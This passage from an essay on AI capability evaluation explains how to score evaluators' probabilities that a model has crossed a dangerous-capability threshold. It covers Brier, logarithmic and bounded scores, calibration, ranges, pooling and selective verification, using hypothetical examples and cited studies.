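A measure called AUC shows discrimination more clearly. It is the chance that a randomly chosen model that had crossed the threshold got a higher credence than a randomly chosen model that hadn't, with ties counting as half. The evaluator who always says 5% gets 0.5, the same as guessing, and the other evaluator gets 0.71. But AUC doesn't measure calibration, so Dimitriadis and colleagues advise against using it as an overall measure. An evaluator who said 90% and 10% for the same two kinds of model would also get 0.71, and a developer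 with a 5% cutoff would guard every model, since both credences are above it.

The solar flare forecasts show both qualities in real data. Flares occurred on about 30% of days, so the uncertainty term is 0.211 for every forecaster.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
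| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 |

The Korean forecasts were almost as well calibrated as the American ones but had less than half the discrimination. The Dublin forecasts had the worst Brier score of the three, yet they may be more useful than the Korean ones. Zhu and Ebert explain that forecasters can correct miscalibration statistically afterward, but not poor discrimination. Without miscalibration, Dublin's score would fall to 0.159 and Korea's only to 0.176.

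Those corrected figures are probably too good, because they come from the same days used to find the errors. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that a decomposition calculated from a sample overestimates what recalibration could achieve. With only a handful of settled cases, a correction might make the forecasts worse. A developer that expects to build up a long record should still care more about discrimination when choosing between evaluators.

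### Measuring calibration

Analysts usually check calibration with a reliability diagram, which plots the observed frequency of an event against its stated probability. A perfectly calibrated evaluator's points lie on the diagonal. Because stated probabilities take many different values, analysts often sort them into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. The binned calibration error is the average gap between the mean stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by the number of probabilities in the bin.

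The choice of bins can determine whether an evaluator looks calibrated. Suppose an evaluator reverses the example above, saying 1% for the models with a 9% chance of having crossed and 9% for those with a 1% chance. In a 0–10% bin, the average credence and the expected frequency are both 5%, so the evaluator looks perfectly calibrated. Splitting the bin at 5% would reveal an error of eight percentage points on each side. The mistake also shows up in the Brier score, which doesn't use bins. This evaluator's expected score is 0.0523, worse than the score for saying 5% every time. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote a review warning that the choice of bins lets an analyst "fudge results", deliberately or not.

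Their own method chooses the bins by merging neighbouring credences until the observed frequency never falls as the credence rises. This removes the analyst's discretion but can't make up for a lack of cases, which is the bigger problem for rare events.

If an evaluator says 1% for 50 models and none has crossed, the 95% upper bound on the true frequency is 5.8%. The record is consistent with good calibration, but also with a rate above Juniper's 5% cutoff. An evaluator who says 5% for 20 models and is perfectly calibrated may well see no crossings, and will then appear to be off by five points, while one who said 0% for the same models will appear to have made no error. With few cases, binned error can therefore favour an evaluator who ignored the danger over one who estimated it correctly.

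Analysts can at least show how little they can learn from the data. Dimitriadis and colleagues draw a band around the diagonal that would contain a perfectly calibrated forecaster's results 90% of the time. For 20 models each given a 5% probability, such a band would run from 0% to 15%.

### Calibrated overall but wrong about biology

Suppose an evaluator gives a 10% probability that the model has crossed a threshold in each of 50 biology cases and 50 cyber cases, and the model had crossed it in 10 of the 100. The evaluator looks perfectly calibrated overall, but 8 of the 10 were biology cases, so the right figures were 16% for biology and 4% for cyber.

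This matters most when the stakes differ. Suppose each missed crossing would cost $1 billion in biology and $100 million in cyber. The evaluator's credences then imply an expected loss of $5.5 billion from leaving all 100 models unguarded, but the real figure is $8.2 billion. If the errors were reversed, the credences would overstate the loss.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) gives a general version of this point. Someone with predictions that are calibrated on a set of cases can work out how many events will occur in it, but not which ones. That is enough for planning if every event matters equally. Otherwise, the predictions need to be calibrated separately on each group of cases with the same stakes. Höltgen proves that someone with such predictions can correctly forecast their total gains and losses, and that approximate calibration gives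 an approximately correct forecast.

A developer should therefore ask for an evaluator's record in the relevant domain. That record matters most, but it is also the least precise because each split of the data leaves fewer cases.

### A record from easier questions

An evaluator might have a long record on questions that settle quickly, such as whether a model will beat a certain benchmark score by the end of the month. Good calibration on those questions is little reason to expect good calibration on capability thresholds, where the evidence is thinner and feedback is rare.

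Scoring benchmark claims and threshold claims together can hide poor calibration on the threshold claims. Suppose an evaluator gave a probability of 5% to each of 480 benchmark claims, and 24 (5%) came true. The evaluator also gave 5% to each of 20 threshold claims, and 4 (20%) came true. Across all 500 claims, 5.6% came true, which looks like excellent calibration, even though the evaluator understated the danger by a factor of four on the only claims that mattered.

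Comparing Brier scores from different sets of questions is also misleading. An evaluator who knows only that the base rate is 5% can score 0.0475 by answering 5% every time. On questions where the base rate is 50%, an evaluator who correctly says 80% for half of them and 20% for the rest scores 0.16. The second evaluator is much more skilled but has a score more than three times worse.

A common fix is to measure improvement over someone who always states the base rate. The second evaluator beats that baseline of 0.25 by 36%, and the first doesn't beat theirs at all. This is more informative, but MacKay points out that dividing by the baseline also rescales the differences due to skill. He concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from sets of events with different frequencies. The safest comparison is between evaluators who judged the same models against the same thresholds.

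### A precise figure from an arbitrary prior

Juniper's 7% depended on a 20% prior; priors of 5% and 50% would have given 2% and 24%, respectively. Publishing only "7%" hides that a lower but still reasonable prior would have put the credence below the developer's 5% cutoff.

An evaluator can base a prior on how often similar models have crossed the threshold, but has to decide which models count as similar. Höltgen argues that every probability depends on choices like this, and gives the example of Angelina Jolie's 87% risk of breast cancer. That figure presumably came from data on women with a particular gene mutation, and doctors who grouped patients differently could have given her a different one. An evaluator could likewise compare Juniper with all assessed models, only the most capable ones, or only those from the same developer.

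Philosophers disagree about whether evidence always determines a single rational credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes an argument that someone with no evidence should give every possible state of the world the same credence, because that makes the worst possible score as good as it can be. Critics think considering only the worst case is too extreme. The rule also leaves the prior arbitrary here, because it depends on how the possible states are divided. The prior for "crossed" is a half if the only other state is "not crossed", but a third if the others are "just short" and "far short".

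A long record would show whether an evaluator's priors tend to work. No such record exists for a new capability threshold, and good calibration on other questions can't substitute for one.

### Reporting a range

Juniper's evaluator could instead report a range, "2% to 24%", which philosophers call an imprecise credence and represent as a set of probabilities. The range would show readers that the evidence doesn't settle which side of the 5% cutoff Juniper is on. Even a wide range can settle this if all of it falls on one side. If Juniper had completed one of the ten intrusions, the same three priors would have led to credences of 42%, 78% and 93%, all far above the cutoff.

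However, ranges are very hard to score. Checking whether the observed frequency falls inside the range won't work, because a range of "0% to 100%" would always be right, just as a verdict of "not ruled out" is.

Under a proper score for ranges, someone who believes the probability is exactly 10% shouldn't expect a better score from reporting 2% to 24%. Someone who believes only that it lies in that range shouldn't expect a better score from reporting 10%, even if the true probability is 10%. So when the true probability is 10%, reporting the range and reporting 10% must have the same expected penalty. The same holds for every other probability in the range.

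No useful score can do this. A reported range gets one penalty if the model had crossed the threshold and another if it hadn't, so its expected penalty follows a straight line as the probability rises from 2% to 24%. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for an honest single figure q is q(1 − q), which is a curve, so the straight line can't match it at every point. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves that the only scores that satisfy the conditions give every report the same score, so they can't tell good evaluators from bad ones.

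Some philosophers have drawn the stronger conclusion that accuracy can never require anyone to hold a range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a supporting result by Miriam Schoenfield that, under certain conditions, every range has a single credence that scores exactly as well whatever turns out to be true. Jason Konek replies that no single score should have to suit every range, because a score for ranges also reflects an attitude to risk. Different attitudes would then need different scores, and each sensible range should have a legitimate score that favours it. The drawback of Konek's approach is that somebody has to choose the attitude to risk before scoring anyone.

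Singh and colleagues get around their own result by involving the forecast's user. If the user always acted on the top of the range, the evaluator would have no reason to be honest about the bottom. So the user tells the evaluator in advance only how a random draw will work, and after seeing the report, uses the draw to decide how to weigh the probabilities in the range. The evaluator then earns a share of the user's payoff.

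A simple version could use the Brier score. If the draw put 70% of the weight on the bottom of Juniper's range and 30% on the top, the combined figure would be 8.6%. The score would then be 0.84 if Juniper had crossed the threshold. Since any weighting might come up, the evaluator has a reason to report both ends honestly.

The method only works if evaluators are willing to judge their own prospects using whatever weights the draw produces. The random draw also adds noise to a record that is already short. The user has to agree to the procedure beforehand, but a published range may reach both a developer who acts on the middle of it and a government that acts on the top.

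## Choosing the score to fit the decision

Two readers who act at different cutoffs can disagree about which evaluator is better, even if they see the same record. The Brier and logarithmic scores give each evaluator a single number, but they do not settle this disagreement because each has a built-in assumption about which cutoffs matter. For rare dangers, the Brier score's assumption is often a poor one.

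### Scores as averages over cutoffs

Take a reader who applies safeguards whenever the credence p is at or above a cutoff c. If the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss counts as 1, the earlier formula for the cutoff means that a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c:

| | p at or above c | p below c |
|---|---|---|
| The model had crossed | 0 | 1 − c |
| The model had not crossed | c | 0 |

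With Juniper's cutoff of 5%, a false alarm costs 0.05 and a miss costs 0.95, in units of $100 million. These are the same $5 million and $95 million as before.

This loss depends only on the decision the credence leads to. At a 5% cutoff, credences of 6% and 90% always have the same loss, so an evaluator who believes 6% loses nothing by reporting 90%. The loss is still proper, because an honest report never has a higher expected loss than a dishonest one. But it isn't strictly proper, which would require every dishonest report to have a higher expected loss than the honest one.

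Exaggeration is penalized once the reader's cutoff could be anywhere, because reporting 90% can lead readers with cutoffs between 6% and 90% to the wrong decision. The statistician M. J. Schervish turned this idea into a theorem in 1989, building on work from the 1960s, and Levinstein (2017) restates it in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*. Adding up the losses at every cutoff c, using any weights m(c), gives a proper score, and apart from some uninteresting exceptions, every proper score can be built this way. The score is strictly proper if every range of cutoffs gets some weight.

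If the model had crossed the threshold, a credence of p leads to a miss at every cutoff above p. If it hadn't, p leads to a false alarm at every cutoff up to p. The two possible scores are therefore:

score if crossed = ∫ from p to 1 of (1 − c) m(c) dc

score if not crossed = ∫ from 0 to p of c m(c) dc

Setting m(c) to 2 everywhere gives (1 − p)² and p², which is the Brier score. Setting it to 1/(c(1 − c)) gives −ln p and −ln(1 − p), which is the logarithmic score. The spherical score comes from the weights 1/(2c² − 2c + 1)^(3/2), which are highest at 50%.

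| Cutoff | Brier weight | Logarithmic weight | Spherical weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 12.8 | 0.38 |
| 5% | 1 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| 20% | 1 | 1.6 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each column shows a score's weight relative to its weight at 50%. The Brier score suits a reader who thinks every cutoff is equally important, while the logarithmic score suits one who expects to face very low or very high cutoffs.

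### Evaluators who say 1% and 10%

Two hypothetical evaluators assess a large group of models, 5% of which have crossed the threshold. One gives every model a 1% probability of having crossed it, and the other gives every model 10%. Neither distinguishes the models that have crossed from those that haven't, and both are wrong about the frequency.

| | Says 1% | Says 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score | 0.0491 | 0.0500 |
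| Expected logarithmic score | 0.240 | 0.215 |
| Expected loss at a 2% cutoff | 0.049 | 0.019 |

Lower is better in every row. The 1% evaluator has a better Brier score than the 10% evaluator, but at a 2% cutoff costs the developer more than twice as much. If safeguards cost $2 million per model and prevent a $100 million loss when the model has crossed the threshold, relying on the 1% evaluator costs $4.9 million more per model than always making the right decision, and relying on the 10% evaluator costs $1.9 million more. An evaluator who correctly said 5% would also lead the developer to guard every model, so the 10% evaluator's error doesn't change this decision.

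The Brier score gets the order wrong because of cutoffs that this developer doesn't have. The two evaluators lead to different decisions only when the cutoff is between 1% and 10%. At any cutoff c in that range, the 10% evaluator's advantage is 0.05 − c, which is positive below 5% and negative above it. Adding up these advantages and disadvantages with each score's weights gives:

| Cutoffs | Who leads to better decisions | Effect on the Brier score | Effect on the logarithmic score |
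|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | The 10% evaluator | 0.0016 | 0.041 |
| 5% to 10% | The 1% evaluator | 0.0025 | 0.017 |

With equal weights, the range of cutoffs above 5% counts for more because it is wider and its largest errors are bigger. The logarithmic score reverses the order because its weights rise steeply as the cutoff approaches zero. About four-fifths of each evaluator's Brier score comes from cutoffs above 10%, where the two lead to identical decisions. That part is the same for both evaluators, so it doesn't affect which one scores better, but it makes them look almost equally good.

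The better evaluator doesn't always get the better logarithmic score either. At a 7% cutoff, the 1% evaluator has an expected loss of 0.047 and the 10% evaluator 0.067, so a developer that used the logarithmic score at that cutoff would choose the worse evaluator. At Juniper's 5% cutoff, the two evaluators have the same expected loss. Low cutoffs are a good reason to prefer the logarithmic score, but a developer that knows its cutoff should calculate the expected loss at that cutoff.

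### Averaging over a plausible range

Decision-makers often don't know the exact cutoff but can rule out most possible values. Flores and colleagues propose averaging the loss over only the plausible range. They were responding to medical researchers who had objected that the Brier score gives weight to cutoffs no doctor would consider.

A developer can get the range from how much worse it thinks a miss is than a false alarm. If it is sure that a miss is between 19 and 99 times as bad, its cutoff is between 1% and 5%. For a range from a to b, with every cutoff in it equally likely, the average loss is:

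average loss = [(y − p′)² − (y − y′)²] / (2(b − a))

Here y is 1 if the model had crossed and 0 if it hadn't. The symbols p′ and y′ stand for p and y after moving any value outside the range to its nearest end. With a range of 1% to 5%, a credence of 10% therefore counts as 5%. (The formula in the paper leaves out the 2 at the bottom, which doesn't affect any ranking.)

Over that range, the expected loss is 0.0485 for the evaluator who said 1%, 0.0335 for an evaluator who said 3%, and 0.0285 for the evaluator who said 10%. The bounded score therefore ranks all three sensibly for this developer, unlike the ordinary Brier score.

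However, the ranking can depend on where the range ends. If it ran from 1% to 10%, the 1% evaluator would come out ahead again, scoring 0.0473 against 0.0523. The order changes once the upper end passes 9%. Flores and colleagues also define a bounded logarithmic score, which spreads the weight evenly over the log-odds of the cutoff. Under that score, the 10% evaluator stays ahead even with the wider range. Developers should therefore choose the range and the weights before they see the results, or they could pick those that favour their own evaluator.

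Flores and colleagues show with real data how much the range can matter. Doctors can offer some women the drug tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer, but guidelines differ on how high a woman's risk should be before they do. Historical standards put the cutoff at 1.66%, and the US Preventive Services Task Force now recommends 3%. The researchers compared four models that predict breast cancer, including one they had trained to do well around a cutoff of 2%.

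| | The other three models | The model trained around 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.155 to 0.156 | 0.193 |
| Bounded Brier score, 1.66% to 3% | 0.00066 | 0.00055 |
| Bounded logarithmic score, 1.66% to 3% | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |

The specially trained model is clearly the worst on the ordinary scores and the best by about a fifth on the bounded ones. This held under moderate changes to the range. A doctor choosing whom to treat should use it, but it probably shouldn't be used to estimate how many women will develop cancer.

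Bounded scores have the same weakness as the loss at a single cutoff, but to a lesser degree. With a range of 1% to 5%, an evaluator who believes the probability is 0.01% gets the same score for reporting 0.01% or 1%, and one who believes it is 8% gets the same score for reporting 8% or 80%. A government with a cutoff of 0.5% would then rely on numbers that the score gave evaluators no reason to get right. The method also assumes that the loss from a miss stays the same across the range while the loss from a false alarm varies, which may not hold if readers disagree about how bad the catastrophe would be.

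### Matching the score to the decision

Flores and colleagues sort scores by whether the cutoff is known and whether the decisions are independent or compete for a fixed number of places. Estimating total risk is a different task because no single decision depends on any one credence.

| What the credences are for | Suitable score | Errors it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on one safeguard with known costs | Loss at that cutoff | Those that don't change the decision |
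| Informing readers with different costs | Bounded score over their cutoffs, or the logarithmic score if these vary widely | For bounded scores, those that matter only outside the range |
| Filling a fixed number of places for closer testing | Share of the chosen models that had crossed, or AUC if the number of places varies | Miscalibration that doesn't change the order |
| Estimating total risk | Predicted total loss compared with the actual total | Those that cancel out |

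When the decision concerns one safeguard with known costs, the developer can add up what its decisions would have cost if it had followed each evaluator. Accuracy is the special case in which the cutoff for applying the safeguard is 50%, so it can hide differences between evaluators that matter a great deal at lower cutoffs.

When a developer combines the credences of two evaluators, the result depends on the pooling rule. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that reports of 30% and 80% can combine to anything from 55% to 86%. Four of the paper's rules lead to the same decision at a cutoff of 50%, so counting correct verdicts at that cutoff can't show which of them is right.

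Lower credences make the problem worse. If two evaluators report 3% and 10%, their average is 6.5%, which is above Juniper's cutoff. According to Tammet and colleagues, averaging is correct when only one of two interpretations can apply and each is equally likely. But if the evaluators started from the same 20% prior and looked at independent evidence, both found evidence against crossing, and combining it lowers the credence to about 1.4%. The developer would apply safeguards at 6.5% but not at 1.4%, whereas with a 50% cutoff the verdict would be "not crossed" either way.

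An outside evaluator whose report goes to developers, insurers and governments can't score its forecasts separately for each probability at which those readers would act. A bounded score works well if these cutoffs are close together. If some readers act at 0.1% and others at 10%, weighting all cutoffs equally would make the score depend almost entirely on the readers near 10%, so a logarithmic score is better.

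If a team has room to test three models further and wants to find as many as possible that have crossed the threshold, only the order of the credences matters. It should pick the three models with the highest credences, even if every credence is ten times too large.

A team that wants to improve its decisions should choose differently, because testing helps only if the result could change what the developer does. Suppose a follow-up test detects 80% of the models that have crossed the threshold and wrongly flags 5% of the others, and that safeguards have the same cost and benefit as Juniper's.

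| Credence now | Decision now | Credence if the test finds nothing | Credence if the test flags the model | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | 0.2% | 14% | $0.5 million |
| 7% | Add safeguards | 1.6% | 55% | $3.1 million |
| 40% | Add safeguards | 12% | 91% | Nothing |

The model with a 40% credence needs safeguards whatever the test result. The model at 7% is the best one to test, because a negative result would probably save the developer the cost of its safeguards. This calculation depends on calibrated credences. If an evaluator reported 40% for a model that should have been at 7%, the developer would test the wrong model.

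The choice between tests also depends on the cutoff. Levinstein compares two experiments for someone with a credence of 50%. The first will move it to either 25% or 75%. The second has a 20% chance of revealing the truth and otherwise reveals nothing. The first has the better expected Brier score (0.1875 against 0.2), but the second has the better expected logarithmic score (about 0.55 against 0.56).

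Suppose the decision is whether to apply safeguards. At a 5% cutoff, the first experiment is worthless because its possible results, 25% and 75%, are both above the cutoff and would lead to the same decision. The second has a 10% chance of proving that the model has not crossed the threshold, which would save the $5 million cost of safeguards, so it is worth $0.5 million. If safeguards cost $50 million instead, the cutoff would be 50%, and the first experiment would be worth $12.5 million and the second $5 million. For dangerous capabilities with low cutoffs, this favours tests that occasionally give a conclusive result over those that always provide a little evidence.

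**Estimating total risk.** For this purpose, the Brier score correctly ranks the 1% evaluator above the 10% evaluator. Suppose 5 of 100 unguarded models have crossed the threshold, and each of those 5 causes an expected loss of $100 million, for a total of $500 million. The 1% evaluator would predict $100 million, which is $400 million too low, and the 10% evaluator would predict $1 billion, which is $500 million too high. When evaluators give every model the same credence, the only part of the expected Brier score they control is the squared distance between that credence and the true frequency, so the evaluator whose total is closer gets the better score.

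This works less well when credences vary, because an evaluator can get individual models badly wrong and still get the total right. A better score compares the predicted total with the actual total, separately for groups with different stakes, as Höltgen's result requires. An insurer that would go bankrupt if it underestimated the total should also penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

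### A practical account of accuracy

Matching scores to decisions assumes that a credence is valuable because of what people do with it. Many philosophers who work on accuracy would disagree, because they treat accuracy as good in itself and use it to argue for rules such as the laws of probability. But their arguments usually work only if the score is proper, and it is hard to see why accuracy alone would rule out improper measures of closeness to the truth, such as absolute error.

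Levinstein argues on practical grounds that someone who wants to make good decisions, but doesn't know which ones they will face, should judge a credence by the loss they expect from acting on it. By Schervish's theorem, that expected loss is a proper score. It weights each cutoff by the chance of facing it multiplied by the stakes. Two people can therefore have good reasons to use different scores, and one person can use different scores for different claims.

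No standard score fits perfectly. Levinstein illustrates this with a homeowner estimating the chance that their house will burn down next year. The difference between 1% and 0.01% matters a lot because it affects how much to pay for insurance, but the difference between one in a million and one in ten million affects nothing. The right score resembles the logarithmic score for small probabilities but flattens out for the very smallest, which is another reason to combine the logarithmic score with a floor on the probabilities.

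Some comparisons between evaluators don't depend on the weights. In the earlier example, the evaluator who correctly distinguished 9% models from 1% models beats the one who always said 5% under every strictly proper score. The choice of score matters only when each evaluator is better at some cutoffs.

The practical account has several limits, most of which Levinstein acknowledges:

- It assumes a single precise credence and a single set of values. An evaluator who can honestly report only "2% to 24%" falls outside it.
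- It assumes that neither the credence nor the decision changes the fact in question. Safeguards don't change whether a model has crossed a threshold, but a developer that responded to a high credence by retraining the model might.
- The score depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. "Crossed" covers both a model just past the threshold and one far beyond it, and a developer might add filters for the first and halt development for the second. Levinstein has no general solution, but leans towards using the finest division a person can manage.
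- It doesn't refute philosophers who think accuracy has value apart from its uses. Levinstein accepts that they may yet find a satisfactory defence of proper scores.

The last objection is weak for capability evaluations, because companies and governments commission them to make decisions. The point about dividing the possibilities is more serious, because an evaluator with excellent credences about a single threshold could still be a bad guide to how strong the safeguards should be.

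### From credences to verdicts

Levinstein derives a score for credences from decisions. In *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, Dorst starts with credences and derives the Lockean thesis, the rule that people should believe a claim if and only if they are confident enough of it.

The argument treats a belief as a bet on the truth. A true belief earns a positive value T, a false one earns a negative value F, and having no belief earns zero. For someone with credence C in a claim, the expected accuracy of believing it is C × T + (1 − C) × F. This is above zero when C is greater than:

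threshold for belief = −F / (T − F)

If a true belief is worth 1 and a false one −2, the threshold for belief is a probability of two-thirds. Dorst credits the philosopher Kenny Easwaran with proving the result first.

An evaluator could use this rule to turn credences into verdicts. If a correct "not crossed" scores 1 and an incorrect one scores −19, the evaluator should write "not crossed" only when at least 95% sure. If a correct "crossed" scores 1 and an incorrect one scores −2, the evaluator should be at least 67% sure before writing "crossed". If neither credence is high enough, the evaluator should believe neither claim and write "not ruled out". Juniper's evaluator, who is 93% sure that Juniper has not crossed the threshold, would therefore write "not ruled out".

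The best-known objection comes from lotteries. Someone with one of about a thousand tickets can be more than 99% sure of losing, yet many philosophers think that person should believe only that losing is likely. Believing of each ticket that it will lose would imply that no ticket wins. Capability verdicts have the same problem. If 20 models each have an independent 3% chance of having crossed the threshold, the evaluator should write "not crossed" for all of them, even though there is about a 46% chance that at least one has crossed. Earlier philosophers avoided this by requiring people to believe whatever follows from their beliefs. Dorst rejects that requirement because it isn't based on accuracy, and argues that people routinely say they "think" things on merely statistical evidence.

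Dorst's answer seems right about ordinary speech, but it makes verdicts harder to use. A government can't conclude from 20 verdicts of "not crossed" that none of the models has crossed the threshold; it needs the credences for that.

Another objection is that if the threshold can change with the claim and the context, as Dorst allows, any odd set of beliefs would satisfy the rule for some choice of thresholds. Dorst replies that the question people are asking determines the values of T and F. Suppose Steve holds 480 of 1,000 lottery tickets and 520 other people hold one each. Asked who will win, Dorst would say "Steve", who has a 48% chance. Asked whether Steve will win or lose, Dorst would say that he'll lose, even though the facts and the credence are the same. Readers of a published verdict therefore have a good reason to find out exactly what question the evaluator had to answer.

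Developers should not use Dorst's rule directly to decide on safeguards, because T and F measure how much people value being right, not how much harm a catastrophe would do. Dorst describes beliefs as best guesses and argues that acting as if something were true requires certainty. Developers can't wait for certainty, so they should act on the credence and their own cutoff rather than on what anyone believes.

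A more recent proposal, *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026), studies scores that always rank a forecast whose best guess is right above one whose best guess is wrong. With three or more options, the Brier and logarithmic scores don't guarantee this. Suppose an evaluator must decide whether a model's capability is below High, High or Critical, and gives these options probabilities of 34%, 33% and 33%. If the capability is below High, the best guess is right, and the Brier score summed over the three options is 0.65. Probabilities of 51%, 49% and 0% give the same best guess. If the capability is actually High, that guess is wrong but gets a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.52.

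Ahmadian calculates the smallest extra penalty for wrong guesses that would prevent this. The penalty makes sense if only the best guess matters. For safeguards, though, the developer would have acted on the second evaluator's 49% for High, and also on the first evaluator's 66% for High or Critical. Penalising the wrong guess would make the score a worse measure of what the developer needs.

### When more capable forecasters score worse

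The choice of score can also reverse a conclusion about which forecasters to trust. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested language models on forecasts of growing quantities. More capable models did better under one proper score and worse under another.

The researchers wrote forecasting questions about Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build empires. They had AI players play the games, paused each game partway through, and gave the forecasting models a written report on the state of the world. For some questions, the models had to give a probability, such as the chance that the Romans' treasury would be larger at turn 180 than at turn 60. For matching questions, they had to forecast the future value itself, as five percentiles from the 10th to the 90th.

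The researchers used the Brier score for the yes-or-no questions and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for the distributions. CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible level of the quantity, here an amount of treasure or a number of cities, whereas the scores in Schervish's theorem average over decision cutoffs.

They then compared the results with each model's rating on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A positive rank correlation means that more capable models forecast better.

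| Forecasts | Brier score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| All Freeciv question types, longest horizon for CRPS | +0.45 (27 models) | −0.42 (28 models) |
| The same distributions, for four quantities that often declined | +0.50 | −0.50 |

The second row is the more convincing comparison because both scores come from the same forecasts. The researchers used each distribution to calculate the probability of exceeding one chosen level, then computed the Brier score from that probability. These correlations describe a tendency across models, not an exact reversal of the rankings.

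Most of the difference comes from the upper tails of the distributions. Suppose two forecasters both give a 60% chance that a quantity will exceed 100, but one puts its 90th percentile at 200 and the other at 2,000. If the outcome is 80, they get the same Brier score, but the second gets a much worse CRPS. More capable models were better at detecting fast growth and raised their 90th percentiles accordingly. When the growth stopped, those estimates were far too high.

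Merrill and colleagues tested this explanation on 50 simulated epidemics, in which cases grew exponentially until an intervention suddenly brought them down. The correlation between capability and CRPS performance was −0.62. When they replaced exponential growth with linear growth but kept the sudden drops, the correlation rose to +0.61, so the drops alone didn't cause the problem.

The pattern also appeared in real data on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, but the researchers had picked those cases because the growth was known to have ended. Their measles data avoids this weakness because it includes seasons whether or not the outbreak was severe. It covers 1,339 seasons in individual states between 1928 and 1962. More capable models did better when forecasting two weeks ahead (+0.64) and worse at 20 weeks (−0.41), while the Brier results stayed flat. Telling the models that the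 numbers described a communicable disease weakened the effect at 20 weeks, to −0.08 among the 23 models in that comparison.

Recognising a risk did not always improve the forecast. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices during the hyperinflation of the 1980s, it wrote that currency reform might stabilise them, but it still followed the trend. Its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

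Merrill and colleagues recommend that forecasting tests use CRPS, the logarithmic score, or Brier scores at several high levels, rather than rely on a Brier score at a single level. This is good advice when nobody knows which levels will matter. But if a hospital needs to know only whether cases will exceed its number of beds, a score at that number would suit it better than CRPS. CRPS gives large overshoots a great deal of weight, and the hospital has little reason to care whether a wrong forecast was too high by 1,000 or 10,000.

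The same distinction applies to forecasts of AI capabilities. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is a yes-or-no claim, so CRPS doesn't apply to it. A developer may also want to forecast how many intrusions its next model will complete, or how long a task it will be able to handle in a year. If one result triggers one set of safeguards, the developer should score the probability of reaching that result. If the developer is deciding how much security to build for several possible levels of capability, it needs the whole distribution, and a forecaster with a good record on yes-or-no questions may not be the best at forecasting that.

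## Finding out whether the threshold really was crossed

All of these scores compare a report with what was true. A weather forecaster learns the answer the next day, but for a capability threshold, somebody has to establish afterwards whether the model had crossed it. That rarely happens, and the cases where it does can misrepresent how good an evaluator is.

### Why threshold claims rarely settle

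Part of the problem is the wording. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that a model would reach its automated-research threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) later acknowledged that this could mean doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers, and said it meant the first. By July there was a second question, whether the threshold would be crossed if AI tools sped up research a great deal but other things slowed it down enough to keep overall progress steady. Anthropic decided that it would not. Nobody could have scored a credence from February without first answering both questions.

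Even a clearly worded threshold may require an experiment that nobody should run. To test Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold directly, researchers would have to give the model to a well-funded team and see whether the team could design and deploy a new weapon. They can use a harmless stand-in, as Hong and colleagues did in their laboratory trial, but then they have to argue about how much harder the real task would be. Cyber thresholds are easier to test. Juniper's developer could pay a company to let the model attack the company's network while its usual defenders respond. An evaluator who wants a record of settled cases should probably start with cyber thresholds.

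Waiting to see whether harm occurs doesn't help much. In the Juniper example, the chance of severe harm within a year of an unguarded release is only 2% even if the model has crossed the threshold. A year without harm would therefore lower the evaluator's probability of a crossing only slightly, from 7% to 6.9%.

Developers also didn't write thresholds with scoring in mind. In its post on version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic describes the original idea as a set of "if-then" commitments, under which the company introduces stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level. The threshold is there to trigger the safeguards, so once they are in place, nobody has to go back and check whether the model really exceeded it.

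### Safeguards and selective verification

Safeguards also remove evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections as a precaution, which made it harder to learn what a novice could have done with the unprotected model. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic described activity it had disrupted since December 2025, including biological misuse. Disrupting it was obviously right, but now nobody knows whether those users would have succeeded.

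This is a case of selective verification, where the chance of settling a claim depends on the verdict. Suppose the careful evaluator from the earlier example assesses 1,000 models instead of 100, with the same error rates. Of the 50 that have crossed the threshold, the evaluator catches 40 and misses 10, so the true miss rate is 20%. The table shows what someone would estimate from the settled cases alone. The figures are illustrative.

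| "Crossed" verdicts settled | "Not crossed" verdicts settled | Hits found | Misses found | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| 10% | 10% | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 10% | 50% | 4 | 5 | 56% |
| None | 50% | 0 | 5 | 100% |
| 50% | 10% | 20 | 1 | 5% |

Settling only a few cases does not bias the score if the same share is settled for both verdicts. If safeguards prevent anyone from learning whether "crossed" verdicts were right, most of the hits go unrecorded and the evaluator looks much worse than they are. The last row shows the opposite bias, which could arise if a developer investigates every model that sets off an alert but files the other results away. The evaluator then looks excellent because almost nobody searches for the misses.

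An analyst who knows the shares can correct for them. In the third row, 4 hits divided by 10% gives 40, and 5 misses divided by 50% gives 10, which recovers the true rate. This fails if no "crossed" verdicts settle, because there is nothing to scale up. It also assumes that the settled cases are a random sample of each verdict, which they won't be in practice. An attack may reveal a miss, but no such event would reveal that a "not crossed" verdict was correct. The best remedy is to choose some verdicts of each kind at random and reassess those models thoroughly, with safeguards off, in a secure setting.

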